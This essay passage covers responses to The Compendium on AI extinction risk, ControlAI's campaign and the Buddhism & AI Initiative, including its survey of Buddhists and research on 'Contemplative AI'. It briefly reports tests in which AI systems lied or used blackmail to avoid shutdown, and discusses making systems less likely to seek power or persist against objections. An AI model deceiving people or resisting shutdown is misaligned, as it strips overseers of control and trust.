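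*The Compendium* calls for global governance mature enough to develop technology with care and justice, which is more an aim than a plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to fill in the details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risk, while people keep access to current, safe uses.

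The five ask much less of their readers, mainly to speak publicly about the risk, talk to people they know and take part in civic life. A reader called Akash liked having a list of specific actions but found it odd that the document describes the most important problem in the world and then suggests posting on Twitter and talking to friends. Akash wrote that people ready to devote their careers to the problem would want something more ambitious.

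One of the five authors replied that they had cut a section explaining how these steps added up to preventing extinction because they couldn't make the point well enough before their deadline. The author conceded that the steps did not add up to a full plan. Several of the five supported *A Narrow Path*, a set of ambitious policy proposals, as that plan. But the *Compendium* author argued that no plan could work until far more people knew about the danger and acted on it. The author also encouraged people to join governments, provided they were willing to be blunt about the risks and to patiently help officials who didn't know what was going on.

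A harsher critic doubted that any of this could work, writing that fewer than a dozen people turned up to protests calling for a pause and that a better-written version of an unconvincing argument would not bring more. By September 2026 the subject had a much larger audience. Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. The Compendium was right that public awareness could grow very quickly. But the surge followed an insider's warning, so it is little evidence that a long document for beginners persuaded many people.

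### The campaign after *The Compendium*

Miotti has the clearest public role in advancing the case. The podcast listing for *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* includes another episode, in which he presented *A Narrow Path* as a roadmap to safe, transformative AI. ControlAI, the nonprofit he came to lead, now asks governments to prohibit superintelligence development as a first step, and to restrict the key abilities that would make it possible. It also tells website visitors that they can take action in less than two minutes, keeping the low threshold that Akash had found odd.

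ControlAI relies less on a chain of reasoning than The Compendium did in 2024. It relies more on quotes from worried Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies, and on tests in which AI systems lied or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is probably easier for a newcomer to follow, but the fears of famous people don't replace the missing argument about goals. ControlAI's two texts don't mention Leahy, Alfour or Shimi, so they don't show what those three are doing now.

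## The Buddhism & AI Initiative, since 2025

Scammell was trying to bring religious practitioners into the debate on how to align AI with human values before he left Conjecture. He moved into a Tibetan Buddhist monastery in London when he joined the company in 2022. He was also living in a monastery when he became an adviser to AI and Faith, which described his aim as bridging the gap between wisdom traditions and new technology.

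He met Peter Hershock, a philosopher who has written about Buddhism and technology since the early days of the internet, through the Future of Life Institute. This nonprofit, which was behind an open letter condemning the pursuit of superintelligence, also gave the Buddhism & AI Initiative its first funding, according to Religion News Service. The amount is not public. A third founder, Alex Sarkissian, left startups to become a Buddhist chaplain. He joined AI and Faith in November 2024, according to that organisation's *Alex Sarkissian*. The core team also includes Ryan Stagg, formerly a digital strategist at the Mind & Life Institute, which holds dialogues between scientists and the Dalai Lama, and Austin Pick, a former administrator at Naropa University, a Buddhist college in Colorado.

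The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and Faith* (2026) describes the funder's wider religions initiative, led by Will Jones, as helping religious groups voice their hopes and fears about AI and resist its harms. So the money came from people who already wanted religious leaders to speak up about the race to AGI, and Scammell presumably wanted the same after *The Compendium*.

### Three reasons

In *The Buddhism & AI Initiative*, his announcement of August 2025, Scammell wrote that the project would get Buddhism "up to speed" on AI as a group with a stake in the outcome. He admitted that this would be awkward, since Buddhism is highly decentralised and mostly Asian, and about half of its 600 million followers, by his count, live in China.

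His first reason was that Buddhists have studied the mind for 2,600 years and have developed detailed ideas about intelligence, consciousness and ethics. Contemplative neuroscience, the scientific study of meditation, is trying to formalise some of these ideas, and he thought they might help with alignment. Meditators learn about the mind by watching states such as anger arise, but it is doubtful that what they learn applies to machines, since a network trained to predict text may have no comparable states to observe.

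The second reason was peacemaking. World leaders take figures such as the Dalai Lama seriously, but Scammell thought Buddhists were much less prepared than the Catholic Church to join talks on AI governance. Peacemaking will be hard even for the Dalai Lama, because the Chinese government regards him as a separatist. Other Buddhists may have better access. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *Why Buddhism and AI?* mentions unofficial dialogues opening in Buddhist circles and a forum in Hong Kong for Buddhist business and technology leaders. It also suggests that meditation could give people in China and the West a common language for moral questions.

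Scammell's third reason, that practice can steady people while AI upends their lives, is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require machines to have minds or governments to listen. Meditation may help people who lose their jobs think clearly about what to do next. The risk is that calmer people will put up with more. The initiative's mission statement, which Samita's *Buddhism & AI* (2026) reproduces, tries to guard against this by rejecting withdrawal and calling for resistance to the concentrations of power behind the AI race.

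### What the first hundred people said

By the launch, the team had spoken with more than 50 Buddhist leaders, AI professionals and social innovators, and had started to map existing projects. The Buddhism & AI Initiative planned to finish the map, work out what was missing, and then help the most promising projects find money. Scammell asked for help from people who could point out what the map had missed, Chinese speakers who could extend it to China, and people doing similar work with other religions.

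That autumn the Buddhism & AI Initiative published *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI*, based on over 100 conversations. Everybody expressed some concern, but few of the people quoted sound like *The Compendium*. Asked about the near future, they mostly named harms that had already begun, such as inequality, screen addiction, misinformation, job losses and environmental damage. AI takeover came up when the team asked about later risks. Many thought AI would speed up existing greed and delusion.

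They were more hopeful about AI as an aid to study. One Jodo Shinshu priest uses language models as a kind of "functional Buddha", and several people welcomed machine translation. But nearly all agreed that current AI can't replace a teacher or a community.

The team acknowledged that its sample consisted mainly of English speakers from North America, Europe and parts of Asia, and leaned towards practitioners already interested in technology and social issues. If half of all Buddhists live in China, the sample largely missed the biggest group. People in a broader sample might well be less worried, since many of the Japanese participants at Conjecture's Tokyo conference had expected a superintelligence to get along with people. One reader had already complained under the launch post that the core team lacked diversity.

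### Enlightened machines

Some projects on the map aim to build an advanced AI that is itself wise or compassionate. Thomas Doctor directs the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a research institute in Nepal whose members propose that care drives intelligence. He sees the bodhisattva vow, a promise to reach awakening for the sake of all living things, as a model for superintelligence. Softmax, a startup co-founded by Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, wants AI agents to discover their own values as they reach and then surpass human intelligence.

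Scammell told Religion News Service in November 2025 that he was unsure whether building and enlightening a superintelligence was the way to a better future. He was more drawn to work that would "help a lot of people understand the problem" and let them play a part. He didn't give his reasons there, but they are easy to guess from *The Compendium*. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a mistake about its wisdom could be fatal, and people would have no reliable way to check beforehand.

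The same month, he heard the opposing view at a two-day symposium in London of about 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners. In *Emptiness and Emerging AI*, Scammell describes a research programme called Contemplative Artificial Intelligence, which tries to give AI systems four qualities: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. Emptiness is the Buddhist teaching that nothing has a fixed nature of its own. The hope is that a system with this insight would be less attached to its goals, and so less likely to seek power or persist with a plan when people object.

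Researchers have tested this by asking language models to reflect on the four principles. The models then did better on a safety benchmark and cooperated far more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. But "Simulators" would lead one to expect this, because a model asked to write as a compassionate character will tend to do so. The result is weak evidence of how the same network would behave in another role.

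*Engineering Compassion*, a later guest post by Sullberg on the initiative's site, shows how hard it is to turn compassion into engineering. Sullberg defines stress as the gap between what a being wants and what it finds, and care as concern for relieving that stress. Suppose an AI assistant looks after a man who has had a stroke and wants to walk again. It could help him with his exercises, or it could slowly talk him out of wanting to walk. Both would close the gap. A Buddhist can't simply dismiss the second option, because becoming less attached to desires is part of the Buddhist path.

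Sullberg replies that a compassionate system must recognise what people need. That is sensible, but it raises the original question again of how to specify what is good for somebody. One reader objected to the whole project, asking whether it was compassionate to use huge amounts of natural resources on "minds" instead of building communities among real ones.

Scammell was friendlier than that about the research he heard in London. He enjoyed the event and reported that some Buddhist teachers there were sceptical but curious. He was interested in the problem of language. Buddhists use words like "emptiness" to point at something they think no concept can capture, while a programmer needs an exact definition. Fionn Inglis, one of the organisers, proposed a benchmark for wisdom, and participants suggested testing whether a model responds angrily when someone asks it the same question over and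 over. A model could pass such a test by imitating patience, and Scammell noted that fluent language is an imperfect sign of wisdom.

### Aligned with whom?

Hershock objects to the usual goal of alignment. He told Religion News Service that, from a Buddhist perspective, "aligning with human interests is the worst thing possible", and pointed to war, hunger, domestic violence and climate disruption. He thinks people need to work on themselves before they align AI systems with what they want. This view seems to conflict with the aim stated in Scammell's AI and Faith biography.

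The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay based on Hershock's scholarship, gives the full argument. It begins by distinguishing tools from technologies. A technology includes the businesses, laws and habits that grow up around tools, which make it harder to give up than a tool alone. A smartphone, for example, stops being optional once everyone else organises their lives around one.

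The essay also distinguishes problems from predicaments. Exhaust emissions are a problem because everybody knows in advance what a solution would look like, and electric cars provide one. Climate change as a whole is a predicament because people want conflicting things and will have to change some of what they want. Engineers treat alignment as a problem of specifying a goal and making the system pursue it reliably. But if people's goals conflict, as those of rival armies do, an AI that serves them faithfully will intensify the conflict.

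The last step of Hershock's argument is that AI systems learn what holds people's attention, and attention shapes what people come to want. Eventually the systems may serve desires they helped create, and people may lose the freedom to choose differently. Hershock calls this a "karmic singularity", using "karma" to mean the way values and circumstances shape each other.

This is a good argument that obedient AI would not be enough, but a weak one against technical alignment, because a system that nobody can direct won't help people resolve their conflicts either. The essay accepts this and calls for work on predicaments in addition to work on safety. *The Compendium* had also counted reconciling conflicting values as part of the alignment problem, so Hershock and Scammell are closer than the quotation suggests. In *4 Ways I'm Thinking About AI From a Buddhist Perspective*, Stagg prefers Hershock's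 word "attunement" to "alignment" because it includes the effects of AI on people and the environment as well as a model's answers.

### The race as a religious question

Scammell's account of the London symposium is the only essay on the initiative's site that clearly names him as its author, though it refers to an earlier post of his. He also gave a talk at the symposium, arguing that the risks of AI and the ideology of the companies building it are deeply spiritual concerns. He promised to expand on this later.

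*Why Buddhism and AI?* may be the fuller version. It has no byline, but Scammell probably wrote at least some of it. It calls AI a spiritual matter that deserves critique and guidance from humanity's wisdom traditions, and he used almost the same words in June 2026, in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Religious Leaders and AI Experts Launch Summer Series* (2026). The essay treats alignment as a doctrine of salvation, since the leading companies expect to hand much of the future to machines and must therefore decide what is worth wanting. It also suggests a real affinity between Buddhism and AI, partly because two copies of the chatbot Claude, left to talk to each other, tend to drift into talk of spiritual bliss and Buddhism. This is weak evidence, because people often write about Buddhism when they discuss consciousness, and Claude learned from what people write.

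The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, also unsigned, appeared in early 2026 and uses *The Compendium* as one of its three main sources. It traces the idea of AGI from science fiction to a few mailing lists in the 1990s, then to companies founded to build it, and then to governments that see it as the key to global power. It argues that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, because the more people expect the winner to take everything, the more money they put into winning. The essay calls on Buddhists to challenge this belief as "wrong view", their term for a mistaken understanding that leads to suffering. It adds that even the promised abundance would feed dissatisfaction, because people who can always get what they want learn to want more.

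Belief explains the investment, but it doesn't mean the technology will work. Another of the timeline's sources describes AGI largely as a fantasy that serves capitalism. The sources agree on the history but disagree about the danger, so the history doesn't show whether the race is a waste of money or a threat to everyone's life. Either way, the history gives Buddhists a reason to oppose the race.

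### Without a Vatican

Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who once developed AI for Singapore's government, told Religion News Service that Buddhists have no central body like the Vatican to speak for them. She doubted that they needed a single document on AI, at least for now, and said Buddhists believe in pausing to watch before they act. Waiting has a downside if AI is moving as fast as Scammell thinks. He said Buddhists were used to coming together, but many were less experienced in working with policy professionals, and they would have to step well outside their comfort zones.

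In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, an example of what a central authority can do. The Buddhism & AI Initiative responded more modestly with *Our Section of the Wall*, named after a phrase in the encyclical. In it, the team offered workshops to Buddhist communities across the United States and Europe, after trying them out for several months. Participants learn in simple language what AI is, discuss its effects on attention and power, and consider what a good relationship with it would be, including not using it. The team adapts each workshop to the group, for example to its work on climate or labour. It also published a larger map of the field. This approach doesn't need a central Buddhist authority, and it matches Scammell's preference for helping many people understand the problem, but reaching hundreds of millions of people this way will take a long time.

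Most public information about Scammell's own work in 2026 is about talks. He was to speak to an online Buddhist group on 13 May and to a G20 Interfaith Forum webinar on 18 June. On 20 June he was to moderate a discussion in London between Geshe Tenzin Namdak, resident teacher at Jamyang Buddhist Centre, and Murray Shanahan, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, according to the centre's *Science and Wisdom Live* (2026). They planned to discuss whether AI could ever be conscious and what it might teach people about the self.

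Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, held a panel with the initiative in March that included Hershock, Shi and a researcher from Softmax. Tricycle's *Can AI Help Your Practice (And Should It)?* announced another panel for July. Dharmasun (2026) listed Hershock, Stagg and Sarkissian among the speakers at a summit in Austria that month, run by other Buddhist organisations.

It is unclear whether any of this has changed how companies build AI. In April, Travagnin (2026) wrote in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that Buddhists mostly use AI as customers and have put far less effort into shaping it. Unlike the organisers of the Tokyo conference, the initiative does not appear to have published attendance figures for its workshops or followed up with participants.
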